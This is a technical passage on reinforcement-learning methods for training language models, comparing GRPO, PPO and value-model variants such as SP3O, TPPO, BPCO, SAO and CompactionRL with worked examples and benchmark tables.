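GSPO clips this number and applies it to every token. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a ratio of 3 raises $s$ only to 1.001, so a rounding error in one token has little effect. But if every token has a ratio of 1.01, $s$ is also 1.01, even though the whole response has become about 21,000 times as probable. The geometric mean is therefore a stable measure of average change, but it is not a true correction for sampling from another policy.

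Lambert explains that GSPO applies its correction to the whole response because the response is scored as a whole. That argument is weaker when a value model gives each token its own advantage. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, GSPO stayed stable for longer than GRPO with truncated importance sampling, even though GSPO did not use the engine's probabilities. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO often needs tight clipping limits, which can slow learning.

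CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps the separate token ratios but never removes a gradient. It caps the ratio and uses it only as a weight:

$$\min(\rho_t,C)\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The rare token that rose to 0.0003 would have no gradient under PPO. With a cap of 5, CISPO gives it a weight of 3 and keeps raising its probability. This lets the policy keep learning from rare tokens, but nothing in the formula stops a token's probability from moving too far. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on the 30-billion-parameter base model without R3, CISPO collapsed but GRPO with clipping did not. On a version of that model already trained to reason, GRPO collapsed instead.

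## 2026: why value models miss changes within a response

An accurate probability ratio helps little if the advantage it multiplies is wrong. The VinePPO experiments of 2024 showed that PPO's value model could predict outcomes well overall while ranking possible next steps little better than chance. In 2026, several teams measured this weakness in more detail and changed how value models learn. Most of these changes improved PPO, though not always for the reasons the teams gave.

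### Flat predictions

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined the value model from a PPO run that trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. They took 64 responses and used the policy to generate between 128 and 256 new endings from each of 19 points in every response. The resulting Monte Carlo value estimates often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the value model's predictions hardly changed and sometimes changed in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening.

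As training went on, the same value model's average prediction over a response separated correct responses from wrong ones more reliably, but a shrinking share of the variation in its predictions lay within responses. Explained variance can hide this pattern, as it did in the VinePPO experiments.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, compared only the direction of changes in the value model's prediction and in a Monte Carlo estimate of the chance of success. At five stages of a PPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base, they took nine points in each of 512 responses and sampled 128 endings from each point to calculate the estimate. Between neighbouring points, the prediction and the estimate moved in the same direction 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last. In one response, the policy correctly wrote that $\sin^2x=0$ when $a=0$, then wrongly claimed that $x=0$ was the only solution.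 The estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, while the value model's prediction rose by 0.04.

Noise in the estimates accounts for some of the disagreement. With 128 endings and a true value of 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a typical error of 0.06, so the measured direction of a small change is partly random. Even a perfect value model would therefore score below 100%. But noise moves the score towards 50%, so it can't explain a result of 45.9%. The two papers also aren't independent evidence, because six of *TPPO*'s nine authors worked on both.

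### What a flat prediction costs

In the failed pencil solution with $\lambda=1$, if the value model correctly predicts 0.6 before the multiplication and 0.9 before the wrong sum, the two steps get advantages of −0.6 and −0.9. If it instead predicts 0.6 before both steps, both get −0.6, and the update no longer penalizes the wrong sum more than the correct multiplication.

At $\lambda=1$, the prediction is only a baseline, so flat predictions make the update noisier without biasing it. Li and colleagues point out that flat predictions can also change which tokens PPO clips when a batch is reused for several updates. Below $\lambda=1$, they do more direct harm because tokens far from the end of a long response get almost no credit.

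### One outcome for every prefix

The first proposed cause is the value model's loss. With a single reward $R$ at the end and $\lambda=1$, every prefix of a response has the same target. Write $v_t$ for the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ for the average prediction over the $T$ positions. Each error splits into two parts, $v_t-R=(v_t-\bar v)+(\bar v-R)$. When we square this and average over positions, the cross term disappears because the deviations from the average sum to zero:

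$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The first term is the error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance of the predictions within the response. Take a correct response with predictions of 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, which equals 0.25 for the average of 0.5 plus 0.09 for the variance. Predicting 0.5 both times would give a loss of only 0.25. Li and colleagues therefore say the loss contains a hidden penalty on variation.

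Even with this penalty, the loss over enough responses is lowest at the true values, as Wang and colleagues derive. Suppose half of all responses take a good second step and succeed, and the other half take a bad one and fail. The true values are 0.5 before the step and then 1 or 0 after it. A flat prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 on every response. Predicting the true values raises the variance term from 0 to 0.0625 but lowers the first term from 0.25 to 0.0625, so the total falls to 0.125. The penalty matters while the network can't yet tell a good step from a bad one, because any variation in its predictions then only adds to the loss.

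The second proposed cause is that neighbouring prefixes are nearly identical. If the last layer of the value model multiplies an internal representation $h_t$ by weights $w$, the gradient for those weights at position $t$ is $2(v_t-R)h_t$. Two prefixes that differ by one token have similar representations and the same target, so their gradients point in nearly the same direction. A response of 4,000 tokens contributes thousands of similar updates that move its predictions up or down together. Li and colleagues found that this similarity was high throughout training and decreased with the distance between tokens.

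They also reproduced the flattening in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. The true values are known in this game, and the value model's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. But the training settings were the same for every grid size, so the value model may simply have needed more training on the larger grids.

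### Training on three prefixes

Both explanations are reasons to use fewer prefixes. Li and colleagues propose Sparse Proximal Policy Optimization (SP3O), which computes the value loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The value model still makes a prediction at every token, and nothing else in PPO changes.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, SP3O's average score over seven mathematics benchmarks was 45.6, compared with 37.6 for PPO and 39.3 for GRPO. On six tests of other kinds of reasoning, it scored 59.3, compared with 52.0 for PPO and 56.4 for GRPO. The errors in how its predictions varied within a response were lower than PPO's by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. These are the positions where SP3O trains, so the figures don't show how much the predictions improved elsewhere.

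The choice of prefixes turned out to matter a great deal:

| Prefixes used to train the value model | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|
| All (ordinary PPO) | 37.6 |
| Three at random | 36.6 |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.7 |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, without the extra late one | 44.1 |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, with the extra late one | 45.6 |

Using three random prefixes did no better than using all of them, so reducing the number of prefixes is not enough. This fits the first explanation. If the software draws new positions uniformly at random for each response, their loss equals the loss over all positions on average, so the pull towards flat predictions is just as strong but noisier.

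Li and colleagues take the result as support for their second explanation, since random positions can fall close together. But in a response of 4,000 tokens, three random positions include a pair within 100 tokens of each other only about 14% of the time. Closeness may also not explain why results were good with three to eight prefixes but dropped sharply at 16, since 16 evenly spaced prefixes in such a response would still be about 250 tokens apart.

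Coverage of the last part of the response may explain more of the gain from fixed positions. Three random positions all miss the final third of a response 30% of the time. Adding the prefix at 95% reduced repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1% but raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so training the value model near the end clearly affects the policy's behavior. Results also varied noticeably between runs in the test of how many prefixes to use. The gain from fixed positions looks real on this model, but its cause is still unclear.

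### Adding up evidence

Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), from Wang and colleagues, changes how the value model forms a prediction. When the reward is 1 or 0, the value $V$ of a prefix is a probability of success, and each new token is evidence that updates it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}=\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}+\log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{P(a_t\mid s_t,R=0)}.$$

The quantity $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$ is called the log-odds. The last term compares how often the token appears at this point in responses that eventually succeed and in those that fail. In the pencil problem, the correct multiplication raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 9. That step is therefore six times as likely to appear in a successful continuation as in a failing one, and the log-odds rise by $\log 6$, or 1.79.

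TPPO's value model outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ for each prefix and adds these numbers up:

$$\hat V_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}f_\phi(s_i)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. It trains on the final outcome with cross-entropy, the loss $-\log\hat V_t$ for a correct response and $-\log(1-\hat V_t)$ for a wrong one, averaged over all positions.

The running sum changes the learning signal but adds no information, since any series of predictions between 0 and 1 can take this form. Each number affects every prediction from its position onward, so its gradient is the sum of their errors divided by $T$, $\frac1T\sum_{t\ge i}(\hat V_t-R)$. Training on a single failed response lowers every number in it, and the earliest ones most. Locating the mistake still requires comparing many responses.

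Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training different value models on responses from one fixed policy. This table gives the share of changes whose direction they predicted correctly, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | All measured changes | Changes larger than one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard value model, squared error | 50.5% (49.2–51.8) | 51.2% (49.6–52.7) |
| Standard value model, cross-entropy | 50.7% (49.3–52.1) | 51.1% (49.5–52.7) |
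| TPPO | 52.7% (51.7–53.8) | 53.9% (52.6–55.3) |

TPPO is only slightly better than chance. Its lead over PPO was larger during full training, at 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points from the second stage onward, partly because PPO's accuracy fell.

The effect on the policy seems out of proportion to this. TPPO raised the average mathematics score from PPO's 37.5 to 45.9 for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 34.6 to 41.6 for Qwen3-4B-Base. With only one response per prompt, it raised the score of Qwen3-4B, which had already had further training, from 54.0 to 64.1. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9 before training, 57.6 after PPO and 73.1 after TPPO, so part of TPPO's advantage over PPO there came from PPO lowering the score.

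Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. Better tracking can't explain this, because at $\lambda=1$ the advantage is $R-\hat V$, so any prediction between 0 and 1 gives every token of a correct response a positive advantage and every token of a wrong one a negative advantage. The sign can differ from that of the Monte Carlo advantage only if a prediction falls outside that range, or if all 128 endings had the same result as the response, which makes the Monte Carlo advantage zero. TPPO's formula keeps predictions in range, which may account for a considerable part of its benefit. A standard value model with cross-entropy and bounded predictions also improved on PPO, though less than TPPO did. The running sum trained with squared error did much worse than either.

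The strength of the PPO baseline matters too. The SP3O and TPPO teams both trained Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged nearly the same seven mathematics benchmarks:

| | Before training | PPO | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (SP3O) | 23.6 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Wang and colleagues (TPPO) | 23.1 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

The scores before training are close, so the tests are roughly comparable. Ordinary PPO in the first experiment beat TPPO in the second. Differences in training data and settings put the two PPO runs 11 points apart, more than either SP3O or TPPO gained over PPO on this model. SP3O's lead over PPO shrank from 8 points on the smaller model to 2 on this one, where PPO worked better than it had on the smaller model.

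### Keeping predictions in range

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, studied bounded predictions directly. An ordinary value model can output any number, even when every reward is 0 or 1. If it predicts 1.2 for a correct response, the advantage at $\lambda=1$ is −0.2, and the update makes correct text less likely. Their method, BPCO, converts the raw output $z$ with

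$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan z\Big),$$

which always lies between the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, a raw output of 10 becomes 0.97.

Qi and colleagues added one change at a time and tested each on 1,460 problems that the starting model could already solve. A sound method should therefore reach a training reward near 1. Ordinary PPO collapsed. Replacing its clipping with DPPO, which limits how much probability an update moves, prevented the collapse at $\lambda=1$ but not at 0.99, where errors in the value model's later predictions enter the advantages. Bounding those predictions made training stable at 0.99 too. Training the value model directly on the final reward, as VC-PPO does, then made progress faster and steadier.

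Before that last change, explained variance had quickly approached 1 while training was still unstable. The value model's targets consisted largely of its own earlier predictions, which it could easily match. Explained variance measured against such targets can therefore be misleading even about whole responses.

BPCO also leaves out advantage normalization. Near the end of training, typical advantages might be 0.02 and −0.02. Normalization turns these into 1 and −1, just as it does 0.5 and −0.5, so the updates stay large when they should be shrinking. It also subtracts the average, which can reverse signs. Advantages of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.2, so the last three become negative. But in Xu and colleagues' 2024 experiments, normalization fixed PPO's poor performance on programming problems. On a larger set of 40,300 problems, removing it helped BPCO only modestly, so the best choice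 may depend on how close the policy is to solving its training problems.

Like VAPO, BPCO raises $\lambda$ with response length, but it uses $\alpha=0.4$ instead of 0.05. This gives the final reward a weight of about $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%, at the first token, compared with practically zero under VAPO's setting. Early tokens therefore depend less on the value model.

Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with a strong PPO-style baseline that already trained on final rewards and adjusted $\lambda$ to length. BPCO did better on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model, so bounded predictions and unnormalized advantages account for these gains. With only one response per prompt, BPCO also matched or beat a group baseline that sampled 16. Both methods used the same total number of responses, but BPCO needed extra memory and computation for the value model. None of these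 experiments measured changes within a response, so they don't show that BPCO's predictions were less flat.

### Responses that run out of space

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found that value models can also err when PPO training ignores responses cut off at the length limit, a practice DAPO had used to improve GRPO. Suppose half the responses to a prompt hit the limit and score 0, while the other half finish and average 0.8. The prompt's true value is 0.4, but a value model trained only on finished responses will predict 0.8. A finished response that scores 0.7 then gets an advantage of −0.1 instead of +0.3, so the update discourages it even though it scored above the average for all responses.

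In an experiment on open-ended programming problems, this mistake led almost every response to reach the limit, even as the average score of the few that finished rose. EasyPPO therefore excludes cut-off responses when updating the policy but still uses them to update the value model.

EasyPPO's second change is to divide each prompt's value loss by the standard deviation of its scores. Even when the value model correctly predicts a prompt's average score, individual responses score above or below it, and prompts with widely varying scores produce the largest gradients. The division stops the noisiest prompts from dominating without changing the ideal prediction, whereas a similar division in GRPO changes what the policy optimizes. However, measuring the spread takes 16 or 32 responses per prompt, and avoiding such repeated sampling is one of the attractions of a value model. The third change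 is to split each batch into four smaller updates, so that scaling down an extreme gradient affects fewer other responses.

In relative terms, EasyPPO's best scores were higher than PPO's by 14.9% on programming, 9.5% on a search task and 2.3% on the 2024 AIME. It was the only method tested that stayed stable on all three, but Zhou and colleagues show only one run per method and task. As with BPCO, the gains came from correcting errors in the predicted value of the whole response, without treating changes within the response specially.

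### A value model that reasons before it scores

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that better training may not be enough, because some values are too hard to compute in one pass. A standard value model reads a prefix and outputs a number after a fixed number of layers. It can do a lot of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. The problems such a network can solve fall in a class called TC⁰. For some decision processes, computing the values is as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, a fixed-depth network cannot compute those values in general, but a model that first writes out intermediate steps can.

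The proof concerns specially constructed decision processes and doesn't show that the values of mathematics solutions are among the hard cases. Shan and colleagues therefore trained standard value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, with ten runs at each size. The errors were about the same at every size and varied widely between runs. This fits the theory, though a poor learning signal could produce the same pattern.

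The GenAC method splits each response into segments of about 120 tokens. At the end of each segment, the value model generates about 300 tokens of analysis and then a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software divides by 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a stronger model is more likely to finish the same partial solution correctly. The trained 8-billion-parameter value model had a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5, which was given the same prompt but had no training on this policy's results.

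In training, the value model receives a reward of $1-(R-\hat v)^2$ for its prediction $\hat v$. If it predicts 0.7 and the response fails, it gets 0.51. Shan and colleagues then tested whether it could pick the best of several candidate segments:

| Candidates | Guessing | Standard value model | GenAC's value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

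The standard value model did better than guessing, so it could distinguish between steps to some extent, but it was wrong most of the time with four or more candidates. GenAC's value model, which reasons first, did clearly better but still missed the best of eight candidates two times out of three.

These better predictions improved the policy only slightly. GenAC averaged 51.9 over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4 for VC-PPO and 50.2 for GRPO. Two more runs of VC-PPO scored 50.9 and 51.2, so GenAC's single run beat the best of them by 0.7 points. The researchers estimate that a GenAC training step takes 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO step, which works out to 3.8 times as much as a GRPO step. They suggest reducing this by using longer segments and training the value model on fewer of its own analyses.

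It is puzzling that GenAC gained only a point or two when its value model ranked steps much better than a standard one. TPPO gained eight points with a value model that barely beat chance at predicting the direction of changes. Different baselines probably explain much of the difference, since GenAC's main competitor already had value pretraining. Both methods also trained the policy with $\lambda=1$ in their main experiments, and at that setting better value predictions can only reduce noise.

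### Showing the value model the answer

A value model is needed only during training, so it can be given information that the policy doesn't have. In the pencil problem, a value model given the reference answer, 41, can identify "36 + 5 = 42" as a failure without computing the sum. The reference answer depends only on the prompt, so providing it makes the true values easier to predict without changing them.

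Qi and colleagues tried this with BPCO. On the set of 40,300 problems, adding the reference answer sped up training and improved results on the 2025 AIME. Adding official solutions helped a little, although only about 7,300 problems had one. On the small set of 1,460 problems, the AIME score rose faster with the answer but peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. In a third test, a language model scored open-ended responses against a rubric. Showing the rubric to the value model raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy.

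*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference answer to avoid training a value model. It follows the same log-odds rule as TPPO but estimates each token's evidence by computing its probability twice, once with the reference answer in the prompt and once without. If a token's probability is 0.4 with the answer and 0.2 without, OPPO doubles the odds of success. This raises a value of 0.5 to 0.67, for an advantage of 0.17. The same evidence adds only 0.02 to a value of 0.95, so most of the credit goes to tokens written while the outcome is still uncertain.

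The estimate is rough because Bayes' rule compares successful responses with failing ones, while OPPO's second reading covers all responses. If a token's probability with the answer exactly matched its probability in successful responses, a token twice as likely with the answer would raise the estimated chance of success from 0.5 to 1, not 0.67. The approximation is worst near 0.5, where OPPO assigns the most credit. As a safeguard, the final outcome sets the sign of every token's advantage, and the estimates affect only its size. So the correct multiplication in a failed pencil solution can get less blame than the wrong sum, but it can't get credit.

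Either the policy itself or a larger frozen model can do both readings. In tests on seven benchmarks, OPPO's largest reported gain on the 2024 AIME was 5.2 points over methods such as GRPO and DAPO. Its lead grew with response length.

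## 2026: agents bring the value model back

GRPO became popular through mathematics problems, where a policy can write 16 answers to one question with fairly little compute. An agent may instead run commands, read their output and edit files for hundreds of turns before a program checks whether it completed the task. In 2026, such long tasks led the Chinese company Z.ai to return to a value model, and researchers began to measure when a value model is worth the extra compute.

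### Why groups suit long tasks badly

Each attempt at a long task takes a lot of compute, and GRPO needs several attempts at every task. *SWE-bench*, a common test for coding agents, consists of real bug reports from software projects. *PEARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such tasks, and generating the attempts took 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many GPUs for generation as for training.

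Attempts also finish at different times. The coding experiments in *Li²SAO* (2026) allow up to 300 turns and one hour per attempt. Suppose eight attempts start together, seven finish within ten minutes and the last takes an hour. GRPO can't calculate any of their advantages until the last one ends. If the trainer updates the policy every five minutes on other tasks, the seven finished attempts will sit unused for about ten updates. With a value model, the trainer can use each attempt as soon as it ends.

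Long attempts can also outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Many agents handle this with compaction, where the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. As *RECAP* (2026) describes, this splits one attempt into segments, and each later summary also covers the earlier ones. One attempt may have a single segment and another seven, and the segments differ in length and starting text. The final reward depends on everything that followed a summary, so it is weak evidence of that summary's quality.

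### Z.ai's return to PPO

In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, about 40 billion of which are used for each token. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team divided attempts into pieces, which it could not easily average. The team therefore switched to PPO, which uses a value model to judge each attempt individually.

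Two papers from July 2026 by Tsinghua University researchers, some of them interns at Z.ai, come closest to a first-hand technical account. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called SAO, and *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extended SAO to attempts with summaries. Both teams report that Z.ai used their method to train GLM-5.2, but they ran their comparisons with GRPO on smaller models.

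### One attempt per task

SAO makes one attempt at each task and uses a value model for the baseline. Because the policy may change several times during an attempt, SAO measures the probability ratio $\rho_t$ directly against the probability that the inference engine recorded. It then multiplies each token's advantage by

$$f(\rho_t)=\begin{cases}\rho_t&\text{if }1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}<\rho_t<1+\epsilon_{\text{high}},\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

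The allowed range for the ratio was 0.7 to 6 in mathematics and 0.2 to 4 in coding. Unlike PPO's clipping, this rule also removes the gradient when a ratio outside the range has moved in the wrong direction. If a token from a failed attempt has become seven times as probable, PPO would lower its probability, while SAO ignores the token. Hou and colleagues accept losing these corrections to avoid unstable updates from badly outdated samples.

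SAO updates the value model twice for every policy update. It freezes the value model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, after pretraining because they had produced unusually large gradients. Like VAPO, SAO raises $\lambda$ with length, but it uses $\alpha=1.5$, so the final reward still has a weight of about 51% at the first token.

Tool output needs separate treatment because the policy doesn't write it. SAO connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

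$$\delta=r_t+\gamma V(\text{start of next action})-V(\text{end of this action}).$$

If the predicted chance of success is 0.5 at the end of a test command and 0.8 after the results arrive, the error is +0.3. Ordinary GAE would step through every token of the output, multiplying the weight of later errors by $\lambda$ each time. Hou and colleagues say skipping the output filters out the environment's randomness, but a lucky result can still raise the advantage because the second prediction takes the output into account.

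They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems with Python and, separately, to fix software. The table gives percentages solved:

| | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit | 84.2 | 54.8 | – |
| GRPO with SAO's masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 29.8 |
| SAO with one value update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 | – |
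| SAO without frozen attention layers | 90.6 | 74.5 | – |
| Single attempts with an average of past rewards as baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 | – |

The GRPO run in the first row collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores come from before the collapse. SAO leads GRPO with the same masking, which is the fairer comparison, by about 3 to 4 points. Masking made a larger difference than that. SAO's lead also depended on how the team trained the value model, since undoing either change in the table dropped SAO below masked GRPO on one of the two mathematics tests. Both methods used 128 attempts per update, but that count doesn't include the compute used to train the value model.

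Hou and colleagues also tried giving every token in a turn the same advantage. After 400 steps, the better of two such versions scored 87.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8% when each token had its own advantage. This is evidence against the view that single tokens are too small a unit for assigning credit, though only for this method.

A value model can also adapt when the task changes. In a simulated writing service, the rewarded style changed repeatedly, for example from cute to classical. After each change, SAO recovered faster than a method that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline, because that average still included rewards from before the change. GRPO can't run in this setting because each request gets only one response.

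### Training the summaries as well

In CompactionRL, the policy writes a summary when fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, then continues from that summary and, usually, the last two turns. It can do this up to three times. The same 30-billion-parameter agent scored 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified when a stronger model wrote the summaries, 50.5% when the agent wrote its own, and 49.0% when a weaker model wrote them. Li and colleagues therefore train the summaries with the same final reward as the rest of the attempt.

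CompactionRL gives every token equal weight, because equal weight for every segment would make an attempt with seven segments count seven times as much as an attempt with one. Treating each segment as a separate response also puts the final reward at the end of every segment, as if success had followed immediately. To correct this, CompactionRL multiplies a segment's advantages by $(\gamma\lambda)^N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens that the policy writes in later segments. For example, with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=1-1/150{,}000$, a segment with 60,000 tokens after it keeps 67% of its advantage.

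Li and colleagues call this an approximation. Exact GAE would carry later prediction errors back across the boundaries, while this correction shrinks the whole advantage, including the baseline.

The main experiments trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and the SWE-bench scores come from 200 randomly chosen tasks:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
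|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| SUPO, based on GRPO | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| CompactionRL without training the summaries | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL without the correction between segments | 63.0 | 22.5 |
| CompactionRL without equal token weights | 60.0 | 21.3 |

CompactionRL beat the GRPO-based method by nearly 5 points on both tests. But without equal token weights it did no better than that method, so the value model alone was not enough to produce the lead. SUPO also uses a group baseline with compaction, by comparing whole attempts and giving every segment of an attempt the same advantage. The difficulty Z.ai reportedly faced was therefore a matter of convenience and quality, not mathematical impossibility.

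### Cheaper substitutes

The researchers behind ReMax and RLOO had argued that short responses need no value model, and later work supports a limited version of this claim. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, treat a whole response as one action, so they need only one predicted value, for the prompt:

$$\hat A=R(x,y)-V(x).$$

Wang and colleagues report that, on mathematics tests, this sequence-level PPO clearly beat standard PPO and matched group methods that need several responses per prompt. The value model's prediction can therefore replace repeated sampling without assigning credit to individual parts of a response.

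Another option is to keep the value predictions but drop the second network. In *SAPO*, Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) reserve two entries in the policy's vocabulary and use the difference between their scores as the predicted value. On household and shopping tasks in simulated environments, SAPO outperformed GRPO and matched PPO's success rate with about 25% less peak memory and 23% less time per training round.

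Strong models can still be trained without a value model. Z.ai trained GLM-5, also from 2026, before it switched to using one. The useful question is therefore when a value model improves training enough to justify the extra memory and compute.

### Scale's comparison across batch sizes

SAO and CompactionRL both used 128 attempts per update, so their results don't show what happens with larger batches. Wei, Pu and colleagues, mostly at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They published the results in November 2026 in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*.

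| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Longest attempt | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens over 64 turns |
| Attempts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Training runs per setting | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Both gave a reward only at the end, as most language model tasks do. The terminal agents typed commands on an isolated computer, and hidden tests graded the result.

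PPO and GRPO started from the same policy, used the same masked objective and trained on equal numbers of attempts. GRPO made up to 16 attempts at each prompt, while PPO made one. Wei and colleagues tested PPO using VAPO's formula for $\lambda$, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. At 0.1, the final reward has almost no weight in the advantage at the start of a long attempt, so that advantage depends heavily on the value model's later predictions. At 0.5 and 1.5, the reward's weight is at least 14% and 51%, respectively.

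These are the average scores on five mathematics tests and two tests of terminal agents:

| | Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
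| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batch size increased. Wei and colleagues counted a lead only if it exceeded twice its standard error. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO led the PPO version with $\alpha=0.1$ in six of seven settings. According to the researchers' summary, it led the other two versions in only six of 16 comparisons, and the rest were ties or PPO leads.

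Relying heavily on the value model was a lasting disadvantage, but using it as a baseline was not. In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda=1$, which uses the value model only as a baseline, scored almost exactly the same as PPO with $\alpha=1.5$.

### Why the batch size matters

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely a batch's gradient points in the direction of the true policy gradient. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match. For a batch of $B$ attempts, it is approximately

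$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine that an unlimited number of attempts would give, and $\nu$ measures the noise from a single attempt relative to the average gradient. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$. Errors in the value model's later predictions lower $c$.

Suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=400$. With 64 attempts, PPO has the higher cosine, at 0.50 compared with 0.37 for GRPO. With 1,024 attempts, GRPO's is higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76 for PPO. The cosines are equal at about 433 attempts. If the noise $\nu$ doubled for both methods, they would be equal at about 867.

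Long tasks tend to be noisier because one reward applies to more actions. As tasks grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's measured noise rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. The crossover also rose with task length. Against PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ in Pendulum, GRPO took the lead at 4 attempts per update for the shortest task, 256 for the middle one and 65,536 for the longest. HalfCheetah, which has more joints to control, was less favourable to GRPO at every length.

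The evidence for the same shift in language models is weaker. GRPO matched PPO at $\alpha=0.5$ by 1,024 attempts in mathematics and by 2,048 for terminal agents. But the batch sizes increased fourfold each time, so GRPO could have caught up anywhere between 256 and 1,024 attempts in mathematics and between 512 and 2,048 for terminal agents, and these ranges overlap. The terminal results also come from one training run per setting, and their error estimates cover only repeated tests of the finished model.

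PPO's value model also had help from information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions in mathematics and the grading tests for terminal tasks. In mathematics, removing this information changed the average test score by no more than 0.3 points. The paper reports no such check for terminal agents, where the hidden tests might be more useful.

### What the value model costs

To compare compute use, Wei and colleagues estimated how many GPU hours an efficient version of each run would need. They counted generation, training of the policy and the value model, and copying new weights to the inference engine. They left out idle time, evaluation and the computers that ran the agents' commands.

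For terminal agents, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ scored 33.8 using 128 attempts per update and 91 GPU-hours. GRPO scored a similar 32.9 using 512 attempts per update and 342 GPU-hours. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the value model, which all the PPO runs shared. Including all of that time would bring the PPO run to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total.

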